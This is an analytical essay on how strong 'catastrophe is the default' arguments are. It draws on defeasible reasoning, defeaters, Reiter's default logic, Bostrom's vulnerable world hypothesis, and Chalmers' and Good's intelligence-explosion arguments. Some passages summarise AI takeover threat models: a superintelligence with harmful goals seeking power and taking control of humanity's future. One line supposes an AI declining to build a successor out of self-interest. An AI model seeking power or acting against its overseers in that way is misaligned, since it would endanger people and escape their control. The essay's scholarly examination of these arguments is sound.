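# How strong an argument that catastrophe is the default outcome can be

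## Defeasible reasons, decisive reasons and defeaters

A default-outcome argument is an argument that a certain outcome will occur unless something specific prevents it. People have argued in this way about population growth, scarce resources, nuclear war and the ozone layer. The literature has taken the argument furthest in the case of artificial intelligence, where a two-sentence version goes like this:

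> A superintelligence could overcome any human opposition, and most of the goals it might have are incompatible with human survival. Unless its makers find out how to give it one of the few safe goals, building it will end in an existential catastrophe.

A superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

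If its premises are true, or nearly true, the argument makes catastrophe the outcome to expect, which is a stronger claim than that catastrophe could happen. It is still not a proof, because the word "unless" allows for ways to avoid the catastrophe. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such reasons for decades, and their work helps to separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether new information could overturn a reason, and whether the reason settles the matter until then.

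### Defeasible, conclusive and decisive

A reason is a fact that counts in favour of believing, wanting or doing something. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives as examples someone's fingerprints on a gun and the fact that calling an ambulance might save a life. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) admits that this account of a reason is hardly a definition, since "counts in favour of" only means "is a reason for", and he thinks that nobody can explain the concept in other terms. Reasons for belief bear on credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

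If every train on a line stops at York, and the 9.15 runs on that line, then the 9.15 stops at York. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Justification and Defeat* (1994), calls reasons of this kind conclusive. They logically entail what they support, so the only way to resist the conclusion is to deny a premise. If the premises are true, no further true information can overturn it. All other reasons are defeasible, or *prima facie* in his older phrase. A defeasible reason creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, but further information can remove that presumption even if every premise remains true.

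In the stock example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. Then she sees a black one in Australia. As Pollock points out in *Defeasible Reasoning*, she has to give up the generalisation, but she has no cause to doubt that the earlier swans were white. In the York train example, nobody could have to give up the conclusion without also having cause to doubt the reasons for it.

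The word "defeasible" came to philosophy from the law. In the late 1940s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it for claims such as "these two people have a contract", which can fail because of exceptional circumstances even when the agreement meets the standard definition of a contract. Roderick Chisholm took the term from Hart and applied it to perception in 1957. Researchers in artificial intelligence rediscovered the idea in the early 1980s under the name nonmonotonic logic.

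The two-sentence argument about superintelligence is defeasible, but this is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because every forecast is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that anyone who makes a prediction has to presume that no unknown factor will interfere with the known ones. If Jones is crossing the street, he will normally reach the other side, but a truck may hit him halfway. Adding the premise that nothing will prevent the outcome would make the catastrophe argument conclusive, but this would gain nothing, because all the doubt would move to the new premise.

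A decisive reason is one that, on everything now known, settles what to believe or what to do. A defeasible reason can also be decisive, because "defeasible" is the opposite of "conclusive" and does not mean "weak". Pollock expects his keys to fall when he lets go of them, because things usually fall when people drop them. This reason is defeasible, since a tornado could carry the keys upwards. It is also decisive, since there is no tornado, nobody has mentioned one, and he knows of no other reason to think the keys won't fall. A person who refused to form an expectation about the keys because tornadoes exist would be making a mistake.

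A defeasible reason is decisive when nothing known defeats or outweighs it, but often something does. Pollock imagines sitting in a windowless room when Jones, who is reliable, comes in and says that it is raining. Smith, who is equally reliable, then comes in and says that it is not. Jones's report was decisive until Smith spoke. It still counts for something afterwards, but the only sensible course is to have no belief about whether it is raining.

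Critics and advocates can both overstate what they have shown about an argument that catastrophe is the default outcome. All forecasts are defeasible, so a critic who shows that the argument is defeasible has shown only that it is a forecast. If nobody has yet answered the argument, it is at most decisive for now, and a new paper or experiment may change that.

### Settling what to believe and settling what to do

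A reason can be decisive for belief without being decisive for action, and vice versa. Pollock illustrates this with two cases in which the options are tied. Someone who finds two picnic sites equally attractive should choose at random, because either is better than having no picnic. A doctor whose evidence favours two diseases equally should not choose at random if neither disease is serious and the wrong treatment would make the patient gravely worse. Neither person knows which option is right, and it would be just as wrong for the doctor to believe in one disease as for the picnicker to believe that one site is better. They should act differently because the consequences of a wrong choice differ. Pollock concludes that an agent first decides what to believe, which may mean recording that it does not know, and then uses that result to decide what to do.

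Someone might therefore find the superintelligence argument too weak to convince her that a catastrophe will happen, but still find that it settles what she should do, because the loss would be so large. Conversely, a person may be convinced that a disaster is coming and have no reason to act in any particular way, because nothing she could do would change it.

W. D. Ross worked out much of this structure for ethics some sixty years before Pollock's paper. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he describes a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but who can prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, only by breaking the promise. He should break it. Ross holds that the promise gave him a *prima facie* duty, which is different from a duty proper. Keeping a promise would be a duty proper if the act were not also of some other morally significant kind, such as leaving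 injured people without help. Whether an act is a duty proper depends on the whole situation.

Ross apologises for the term "prima facie", because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be an illusion, whereas he means an objective fact about one element of the situation. The promise still counts even though the accident outweighs it. Ross has no formula for deciding which duty wins. A person studies the situation as fully as they can until they form "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more incumbent than the others, and they are then bound to think that duty their own. In the case of action, then, a decisive reason can remain defeasible, because a person has to act on their opinion even though it could be mistaken.

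Parfit's account raises a difficulty for this way of talking, because he ties reasons to facts and rationality to beliefs. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump; he only thinks he has. Conversely, a patient who doesn't know that a dangerous treatment would save her life has most reason to take it, though it would be irrational for her to do so. In his later work Parfit calls reasons decisive when they support one act more strongly than any other, so that the person ought to do it. If these reasons depend on the facts, nobody can say today whether the catastrophe argument gives a decisive reason to hold back from building superintelligence, since the answer depends on how the superintelligence would behave. Parfit also allows for an "ought" that depends on a person's evidence, and only this one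 is useful to people who have to decide before they find out. This report's definition of a decisive reason uses the evidence-based sense, since it includes the phrase "on everything now known".

Even then, a reason has to outweigh its competitors one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* sets out a standard principle on which an option is permissible when the reasons for it are not weaker than the reasons for any alternative, and required when it is the only permissible option. The weight of a reason may also change with the alternative. The entry takes a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a passer-by can save a child from a burning building but suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. The reason to stand and watch is heavy when the alternative is saving the child, because standing by spares her the burns.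 Say it weighs 500 units and the reason to save the child weighs 100. The same reason weighs nothing when the alternative is keeping the promise, since she escapes the burns either way, so the reason to keep the promise outweighs it with a weight of only 25.

As with the burns, how strong a reason for action the catastrophe argument provides depends on the options being compared. The danger of catastrophe may be a strong reason to choose not building a superintelligence over building one now, but it gives no reason to choose between two equally dangerous ways of building one.

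### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is information that removes or reduces the support a reason gives. Pollock saw that defeaters work in two ways, while most earlier writers had noticed only one.

The familiar way to defeat a defeasible reason is to give a reason for thinking its conclusion false, as the black swan and Smith's report about the rain do. Pollock calls such information a rebutting defeater. The other way is to give a reason to think that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case, which is called an undercutting defeater. For example, an object's looking red is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red. If someone learns that red lights are shining on the object, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not, she should stop inferring the colour from the look. Normally the object would not look red unless it were red, but under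 these lights it might. She has still learned nothing that suggests the object is some other colour, since red things look red under red light too.

Ethics has a parallel. When the accident outweighs Ross's promise, the promise still counts for something, but if it had been extracted by threats, it might never have counted at all. *Weighing Reasons* describes the threat as disabling the promise rather than outweighing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning likens this kind of disabling to Pollock's undercutting.

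A strong rebuttal gives a person grounds to think that the object is not red, whereas an undercutting defeater only returns her to what she had reason to believe before she looked. If she already had good reason to expect a red object, say because she had ordered one, she should still think it is red.

The same holds for the superintelligence argument. Good evidence that a particular system will leave humanity unharmed would rebut the conclusion for that system. If the inference from "it has the wrong goals" to "it will take control" turned out to be reliable only for machines that pursue a single fixed goal without limit, and the system was not such a machine, that would undercut the argument. It would not show that the system was safe, and any other grounds for worry would remain. A discovery that nobody can build a superintelligence would remove a premise but leave the inference intact.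 People tend to call all three "refuting the argument", but they justify quite different degrees of relief.

Defeaters are themselves conclusions of arguments, and most of those arguments are defeasible, so they can be defeated in turn. Pollock illustrates this by extending his swan example. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white. People sometimes say false things, so his report does not prove the point, but it is a rebutting defeater for the generalisation from the observed swans. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This does not show that Herbert is wrong about swans, since he could be right by accident, but it undercuts the inference from his report to the colour of swans. The original reason for believing that all swans are white is then restored.

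To work this out, we first accept every argument that nothing attacks. We then reject any argument that an accepted argument defeats, along with anything that depends on it. Once we have rejected all of an argument's attackers, we accept that argument, provided that we also accept its premises. Nothing attacks Simon's argument, so we accept it. We therefore reject Herbert's argument and accept the first one.

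Refuting an objection to a reason restores the reason's earlier strength but does not increase it. After Simon's remark, a person who had seen three white swans before Herbert spoke has still seen only three. Similarly, refuting a bad objection to the catastrophe argument restores the strength the argument had before, which may have been great or small.

The method cannot start when no argument is free from attack. This happens when two arguments with contradictory conclusions, such as Jones's and Smith's about the rain, rebut each other and nothing else bears on the matter. Pollock thinks one should then accept neither conclusion. He calls this collective defeat, and he rejects the view, which some people in artificial intelligence held, that a reasoner may accept either one.

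An argument in such a deadlock can still block other arguments. Suppose that a fixture list gives a reason to believe that this afternoon's cricket match will go ahead, and that rain would stop it. Smith and Jones have cancelled each other out, so nobody in the windowless room can conclude that it is raining, but the unresolved argument for rain still prevents them from concluding that the match will go ahead. Pollock distinguishes outright defeat, which leaves an argument powerless, from provisional defeat, which leaves it able to block others. Koons (2021), in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, reports a later version of Pollock's theory, which considers every coherent way of marking the arguments as standing or fallen. An argument that stands on some of these markings and falls on others is provisionally defeated, and only one that stands on all of them supports a warranted belief.

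This means that a rebuttal exactly as good as the argument for disaster shows only that nobody should conclude that disaster will happen. It does not justify the conclusion that all will be well, or any further conclusion that depends on it, such as that a given project is safe to start. To justify those conclusions, optimists would need to defeat the argument outright.

### Reiter's default rule

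The computer scientist Ray Reiter gave the word "default" an exact meaning in 1980. Programs that reason about the world have to draw conclusions from incomplete information and withdraw them later, as a doctor may start treatment before all the tests are in and then revise the diagnosis. This is called nonmonotonic reasoning. Antoniou (1999), a survey of the field, contrasts it with deduction, in which a statement that follows from a set of premises $M$ also follows from any larger set $M'$ that contains $M$. In nonmonotonic reasoning, the statement may not follow from $M'$.

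Reiter's default logic adds special rules of inference to ordinary logic. Each has the form

$$\frac{\alpha : \beta_1, \dots, \beta_n}{\gamma}$$

In *Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, a default rule has a prerequisite $\alpha$, justifications $\beta$ and a consequent $\gamma$. A reasoner who has established $\alpha$ may conclude $\gamma$ if each of the $\beta$s is consistent with everything she accepts. "Consistency condition" is a clearer name than "justification", because she needs no evidence for the $\beta$s.

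The usual illustration is the rule that birds fly:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Bird}(x) : \mathrm{Flies}(x)}{\mathrm{Flies}(x)}$$

A default rule lets us conclude that a bird flies if its flying is consistent with what we know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* applies this rule to a bird named Tweety. At first we know only that Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that Tweety flies. Then we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The rule's prerequisite still holds, because penguins are birds, but Tweety's flying is no longer consistent with what we know, because penguins do not fly. We therefore withdraw the conclusion, but we can still apply the rule to other birds.

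A claim about catastrophe fits the same mould. Let $\mathrm{Built}(s)$ mean that someone has built a superintelligence $s$, and $\mathrm{Cat}(s)$ that $s$ brings about an existential catastrophe:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Built}(s) : \mathrm{Cat}(s)}{\mathrm{Cat}(s)}$$

Suppose a laboratory has built $s$ and nothing else is known about it. The rule yields $\mathrm{Cat}(s)$. Now suppose the laboratory proves that $s$ has safe goals, and everyone accepts that a system with safe goals causes no catastrophe. $\mathrm{Cat}(s)$ now contradicts what is known and must be withdrawn, like the conclusion about Tweety. Whatever made the goals safe is a preventer, an event or action in the world that stops the outcome, and the proof is a defeater. Only the proof changes what a reasoner may conclude, because the rule would still yield $\mathrm{Cat}(s)$ if the goals were safe and nobody knew.

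Written like this, though, the rule makes no room for undercutting. Go back to the object under the red lights and write "if it looks red, and its being red is consistent with what is known, conclude that it is red". The news about the lights does not contradict the object's being red. The condition holds, and the rule delivers exactly the conclusion that Pollock warns against. The remedy is to write the absence of each defeater into the middle of the rule. For a reason $P$, a conclusion $Q$ and defeaters $R_1$ to $R_n$, Pollock gives

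$$\frac{P : \neg R_1, \dots, \neg R_n}{Q}$$

If a rule includes the condition "no red lights are shining on it", it doesn't support the inference when red lights are on. A rule about superintelligence would likewise need a condition for each thing that could let us build the system without losing control of it.

Such a list of exceptions may have no end. In 1982 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to argue that logic was unsuited to common sense. Birds fly, for example, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions someone may think of. John McCarthy responded in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) with his own method, circumscription, which groups the exceptions under one word, "abnormal", and presumes that the world contains as little abnormality as the known facts allow. The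 reasoner then doesn't have to list the exceptions, but the method doesn't establish whether the case in front of her is a normal one. When the case is a machine unlike anything that has existed before, whether it is normal is a large part of what people disagree about.

One limit of Reiter's rule is that ignorance makes its condition easy to satisfy. Someone who doesn't know that penguins can't fly will conclude that Tweety flies even after hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, someone who has never looked for evidence against a catastrophe will find a catastrophe consistent with everything she knows.

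Anyone can also write a rule pointing the opposite way. Humanity has survived every technology so far, so someone might propose a rule that if something is a new technology, and humanity surviving it is consistent with what is known, one should conclude that humanity survives. A superintelligence satisfies the prerequisites of both this rule and the catastrophe rule. The conclusion of whichever rule is applied first blocks the other rule. Standard default logic allows either result. Pollock prefers a stricter version that accepts only conclusions that follow regardless of the order in which the rules are applied, and that version accepts neither conclusion.

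Many systems break ties of this kind by preferring the more specific rule, which is why "penguins do not fly" beats "birds fly". Defenders of the catastrophe argument can appeal to the same principle, in effect claiming that superintelligence is an exception among technologies, as penguins are among birds. They may well be right, but showing this requires an argument about superintelligence, which the principle alone cannot supply.

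Reiter's rule also contains no number. "Birds fly" goes into the formula in the same way whether 99 per cent of birds fly or 60 per cent do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "birds fly" could be true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird unable to fly, because the statement is about what is normal for birds. Pollock describes one form of defeasible reasoning that does start from a probability, the statistical syllogism: this is an $A$, the probability of an $A$ being a $B$ is high, so this is a $B$. The high probability is a premise that someone has to supply. Reiter's rule has no such premise, so accepting "catastrophe by default" in his sense does not yet commit a person to any credence in catastrophe.

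Even a very high probability does not always justify an outright conclusion. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, the chance that a given ticket loses is 0.999999, so by the statistical syllogism we should conclude that it will lose. But the same reasoning applies to every ticket, and one of them has to win, so Pollock treats the million conclusions as a case of collective defeat. Henry Kyburg, who devised the puzzle, disagrees and thinks it reasonable to believe of any single ticket that it will lose. Pollock replies with the example of a ticket that costs one dollar and pays a billion if it wins. It returns a thousand dollars on average, so a rational person buys it. Someone who was justified in believing outright that the ticket would lose should refuse it whatever the prize, which is absurd. A buyer may believe that the ticket is very unlikely to win, but with a prize that large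 she needs to estimate how unlikely.

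## What it means to call an outcome the default

Reiter's rule gives the word "default" one exact meaning, but people who call a disaster the default outcome seldom have his rule in mind. They may mean any of these:

- The disaster will happen if nobody intervenes.
- It is the most probable outcome, allowing for the interventions people are likely to make.
- It is the normal outcome, so its failure to happen would need explaining.
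- Most of the possibilities lead to it.
- We should presume that it will happen until someone shows otherwise.

A small example distinguishes these. A boulder is rolling towards a house. The owner stands beside a lever with ten settings, one of which opens a trench in the boulder's path. She knows which setting it is, has used it before, and is about to use it again.

Disaster is the default in the sense that the boulder will flatten the house if nobody intervenes. It is still improbable, because the owner is about to intervene. Nine of the ten settings lead to disaster, but that doesn't affect the probability, because she isn't choosing a setting at random. A passer-by who sees the boulder and the house but not the owner should presume that the boulder will hit the house, and drop that presumption when someone points her out.

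The normal outcome is harder to identify. We could call the house's survival normal, because if the boulder hit it despite the owner and her lever, we would want to know what had gone wrong. But someone describing the hillside could equally say that boulders there normally roll into the house, and that this one did not because of the owner.

| Meaning of "default" | What supports it | What defeats it | Does it imply high probability? | Is disaster the default for the house? |
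|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens if nobody intervenes | A process that leads to the outcome when people leave it alone | Evidence that the process would stop or fail by itself | Only if effective intervention is unlikely | Yes |
| It is the most probable outcome | All the evidence, including evidence about how people will respond | Evidence that makes another outcome more probable | Yes if there are two outcomes; with many, the likeliest may fall below one half | No |
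| It is the normal outcome | An account of why it happens in ordinary conditions | Exceptions that no outside factor explains | No, because a normal outcome can be rare | It depends on whether the owner is part of the ordinary conditions |
| Most possibilities lead to it | A list of the possibilities and a count | A better way of counting, or evidence that some possibilities are likelier than others | Only if the possibilities are about equally likely, as the principle of indifference assumes | Yes, if we count lever settings |
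| We should presume it | A rule for cases of this kind, or a rule of debate about who has to prove what | Information about the case at hand | No | Yes for the passer-by, until she learns of the owner |

Reiter's rule expresses a presumption. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), a paper on what makes one event the cause of another, also uses "default" to mean what a reasoner assumes without further information, and distinguishes this from what is typical and what is normal.

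### If nobody intervenes

Let $N$ mean that nobody intervenes and $D$ that the disaster happens. Then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid N)\,P(N) + P(D \mid \neg N)\,P(\neg N)$$

Suppose the boulder would hit the house 99 times in 100 if nobody intervened, the owner fails to act one time in 50, and the trench always works. The probability of disaster is $0.99 \times 0.02 + 0 \times 0.98$, or about 2 per cent. Someone who calls disaster the default because it will happen if nobody intervenes is claiming that $P(D \mid N)$ is high, without yet estimating the other terms.

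The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as putting the chance that humanity doesn't get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. That figure already allows for the efforts he expects people to make. He suggests that the default risk, under business as usual, would be about 1 in 3.

$N$ can be true because the owner chose to do nothing or because something stopped her from acting. Suppose she has better eyesight than we do, and would leave the lever alone only if the boulder were going to miss. Her doing nothing would then be evidence that the boulder will miss, and $P(D \mid N)$ would be low. But if the boulder is on course for the house, it would destroy the house if somebody tied her hands. A claim about what happens if nobody intervenes is about this second case. *Graded Causation and Defaults* expresses such a claim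 as $[X = x]\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ would hold if something from outside set $X$ to $x$, whatever would otherwise have determined it. Governments, too, may leave a technology alone because it has turned out to be harmless, in which case the record of what happened when they did nothing will make doing nothing look safer than it is.

"Nobody" also needs defining. If a neighbour would pull the lever whenever the owner failed to, the owner would keep her house even if she did nothing, but she would lose it if everybody did nothing. David Chalmers's qualifier "absent defeaters" raises the same issue. His "defeaters" are events that would prevent an outcome, and readers need to know which events he is setting aside.

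Acting to prevent a disaster doesn't refute the claim that it would have happened otherwise. Toby Ord gives two reasons for lowering his estimate of the risk from climate change since he wrote *The Precipice*. People's efforts have brought emissions below what they would have been under business as usual, and there is new evidence that temperature is less sensitive to emissions than he had feared. The new evidence counts against the old claim about business as usual, but the efforts don't, because they are a departure from business as usual.

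### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most explicit argument of this kind about technology in general is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Since we can't un-invent anything, we will eventually draw a black ball if the urn contains one and we keep drawing.

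Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. He imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have persuaded some colleagues to keep quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and by then many people would have hidden supplies. Bostrom expects that hundreds of the people able to destroy a city would do it, out of hatred, for extortion, in delusion or just to see what happens.

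The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
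- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade, a threshold well below existential catastrophe.

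Devastation could come about in several ways. In the glass-and-battery case, mass destruction is too easy. Powerful states could also have an incentive to cause it, as they would if a nuclear first strike could wipe out the other side's arsenal. Or very many people could each gain from a slightly harmful act and the harms could add up, as they would if greenhouse gases were on course to warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Lastly, a technology may carry a hidden danger, so that even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it by mistake. Physicists correctly calculated before the first nuclear test, in 1945, that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But they predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test of 1954 and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

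Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. Halting technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though it may be possible to slow especially dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives does little when a handful of destroyers is enough. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number needed is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing, together with strong global governance, would give general protection. The policing might mean that everyone wears cameras and microphones, which would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such a system, and grants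 that an overall judgement would have to include them.

The word "default" has two meanings in this argument. The default condition is the order that persists unless people change it, and the default outcome is the devastation that follows if that order persists while technology advances. Neither meaning specifies how likely people are to change it. Bostrom states that the hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed". He also considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Someone who thought the hypothesis 60 per cent likely to be true, and a vulnerable world 70 per cent likely to stabilise itself in time, would put the probability of devastation by this route at about 18 per cent.

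The hypothesis doesn't require most inventions to be dangerous, either. One black ball is enough if people keep drawing.

### Losing the assumption of inaction

An argument can easily shift from what would happen if nobody intervened to what will probably happen. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, which summarizes a common argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, makes this shift in its last paragraph.

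AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, bases its argument on two assumptions. The first is that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI, meaning systems that equal the best humans at nearly every task and far surpass them at some. The second, labelled "Inaction", is that people will take no further special action to reduce the existential risk from such systems. AI Impacts assumes this because the argument is meant to inform decisions about whether to act, "not because such efforts are unlikely".

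The argument has three premises. First, at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. Second, the outcomes that goal-directed systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. Third, if most superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because those systems will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain control of its future. AI Impacts concludes that creating superhuman AI is likely, "by default", to bring about a future as bad as human extinction.

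So far this is a claim about what happens without special efforts. But in the closing paragraph, on why the argument matters, AI Impacts concludes that humanity "faces a large risk" if the argument succeeds and people will develop superhuman AI. This drops the condition that people make no special efforts. To infer a high probability of catastrophe, one would also have to assume that people will make no such efforts or that their efforts will probably fail. AI Impacts had expressly declined to claim that such efforts are unlikely.

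The sentence can be read charitably. We might say that the house faces a large risk from the boulder and mean only that somebody should do something. On that reading the sentence is not mistaken, and the practical recommendation that the problem deserves resources is unaffected. AI Impacts rightly makes that recommendation depend on whether people can improve the situation and on what other problems exist.

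Which probability a person needs depends on what she is deciding. The owner at the lever needs to know what will happen if she doesn't pull it. A buyer deciding what to pay for the house needs the overall probability that it will be standing tomorrow. If the owner used the buyer's figure, she might conclude that she needn't pull the lever because disaster is improbable, when disaster is improbable only because she is going to pull it.

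In the same text, AI Impacts also supports the premise about bad goals partly by claiming that most possible goals give a system reasons to seek power. Further argument is needed to show that this is true of the goals developers are likely to produce.

The central thesis in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), an outline of Bostrom's book, is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of a superintelligence explosion. This most naturally means that catastrophe may well follow unless someone prevents it, since the outline next argues for finding ways to control a superintelligent system. Reading "default" as "most probable" would make the claim stronger than "plausible" can support.

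### Normal outcomes and lottery tickets

The philosopher Martin Smith agrees with Pollock that someone holding a lottery ticket isn't entitled to conclude outright that it will lose. But his reason is different, and it gives a precise meaning to calling an outcome normal.

In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith imagines that a random number generator sets his computer screen's background colour. Out of a million possible values, 999,999 make the screen blue and one makes it red. Smith turns the computer on and leaves the room, knowing only that blue is 99.9999 per cent likely. Bruce, who knows nothing about the generator, walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce runs the greater risk of error, because hallucinations and odd lighting, though rare, are more likely than one in a million. Still, Bruce seems entitled to say that the screen is blue, while Smith should say only that it is overwhelmingly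 likely to be.

Smith explains that if Bruce turned out to be wrong, something would have to account for the error, such as a trick of the light. Smith himself could be wrong simply because the generator produced the one red value, which needs no more explanation than any of the blue ones.

Smith makes this exact by ranking possible worlds (complete ways things might be) by how normal they are, where abnormal events are those that call for special explanation. Evidence $E$ *normically supports* a proposition $P$ if, among the worlds where $E$ is true, $P$ is true in all the most normal ones. Bruce's evidence normically supports "the screen is blue", but the rules of a fair lottery do not normically support "this ticket will lose", because this ticket wins in some of the most normal worlds. Smith holds that a belief is justified only if the evidence normically supports it. A ticket holder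 may therefore believe that she will very probably lose, but not that she will lose.

An outcome can also be normal without being frequent. Smith's example is Tim, who would always be home by six if roadworks didn't delay him day after day. In this sense Tim is normally home by six even if he usually gets home later, because an outside factor explains his late arrivals.

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020) extends the idea to disasters, using two cases from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. One bomb will explode if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The other will explode if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a one in fourteen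 million chance of exploding. If risk depends on normality, the lottery bomb is riskier, because those six numbers coming up would need no special explanation. In a survey of 105 people, respondents tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the two risks equal. *Varieties of Risk* suggests that we may need both notions of risk, one based on probability and one on normality.

Smith describes a drawback of his own account in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*. If someone is about to flip 100 fair coins, we aren't justified on his account in believing outright that they won't all land heads, since that sequence needs no more explanation than any other. The philosophers Goodman and Salow avoid this by counting sequences with close to 50 heads as more normal. With a probability threshold of 0.9, we are justified on their theory in believing that there will be between 42 and 58 heads.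 The theory also requires any justified belief to be more probable than the threshold, so an appeal to normality could justify a belief in disaster only if disaster were highly probable too. Smith objects that if each sequence were a lottery ticket, then on their view someone holding a ticket with 59 heads would have reason to pay to swap it for one with 58, although both have the same chance of winning.

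### Is doom more like a lottery or a law?

Smith compares normic support to scientific laws that hold only when other things are equal, and whose exceptions have explanations. Arguments for doom often combine a claim that resembles such a law with one that resembles the odds in a lottery. For example, they may claim that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are incompatible with human survival. If its makers' methods pick a goal more or less at random, a harmless goal would be like a winning lottery ticket, very unlikely but needing no further explanation. On Smith's account, this would justify believing that the goal will very probably be harmful, but not that it will be. The claim that a superintelligence with a harmful goal would take control is more like a law, because if such a system left everyone alone, we would want to know what had stopped it.

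Bostrom's cases divide in a similar way. If a nuclear first strike were safe and profitable and no state launched one, or if billions of people passed up an easy gain, there would have to be a reason. The glass-and-battery bomb is closer to a lottery, because Bostrom argues that any randomly selected person has a small chance of wanting to use it. If those chances were purely random, then on Smith's account a century in which nobody used the bomb would be like a run of 100 heads, astonishingly unlikely but in no need of explanation. That is a strange result, because most people would look for an explanation and would probably be right to.

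The difference matters when the disaster doesn't happen. A forecaster who thinks that a certain kind of technology normally ends in disaster can keep her view after a long run of escapes, as we can keep ours about Tim, as long as she can point to an independent factor that explains each one. If she can't, the escapes are evidence against her view. A forecaster who thinks that each new technology is a draw from a lottery with almost no winning tickets can't defend her view this way, because a long run of wins is strong evidence that she has the odds wrong.

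It matters much less to someone deciding whether to take the risk. Suppose a panel has a million buttons, all but one of them lethal, and there is no way to tell which one is safe. On Smith's account, a person is not justified in believing that any particular button will kill her, but she still shouldn't press one.

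## Conclusions that hold only absent defeaters

Anyone who argues that an outcome will happen unless something prevents it has to decide what counts as prevention. The philosopher David Chalmers made that decision explicitly when he restated an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns this into three premises and a conclusion, all with the same qualification:

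1. Absent defeaters, there will before long be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Once there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI of that kind exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He takes a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He concludes only that superintelligence will arrive. He thinks it could end disease and poverty, or end the human race.

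Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He supports the second premise by arguing that people can usually improve a program or learning algorithm once it works. The third depends on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are better at designing intelligent systems by at least a proportionate amount.

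All this shows, at most, that people and their machines will be *able* to create a superintelligence. Chalmers adds the qualification "absent defeaters" because they might still not do it. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, "from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". He assumes that someone who can do a thing, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Defeaters are therefore either situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational. People might lose interest in building such systems, or governments might stop them by law or by force. An AI more intelligent than any human might also decline to build a successor, perhaps because it realised that doing so was not in its interests. Chalmers thinks that motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but that it is far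 from obvious that there will be any.

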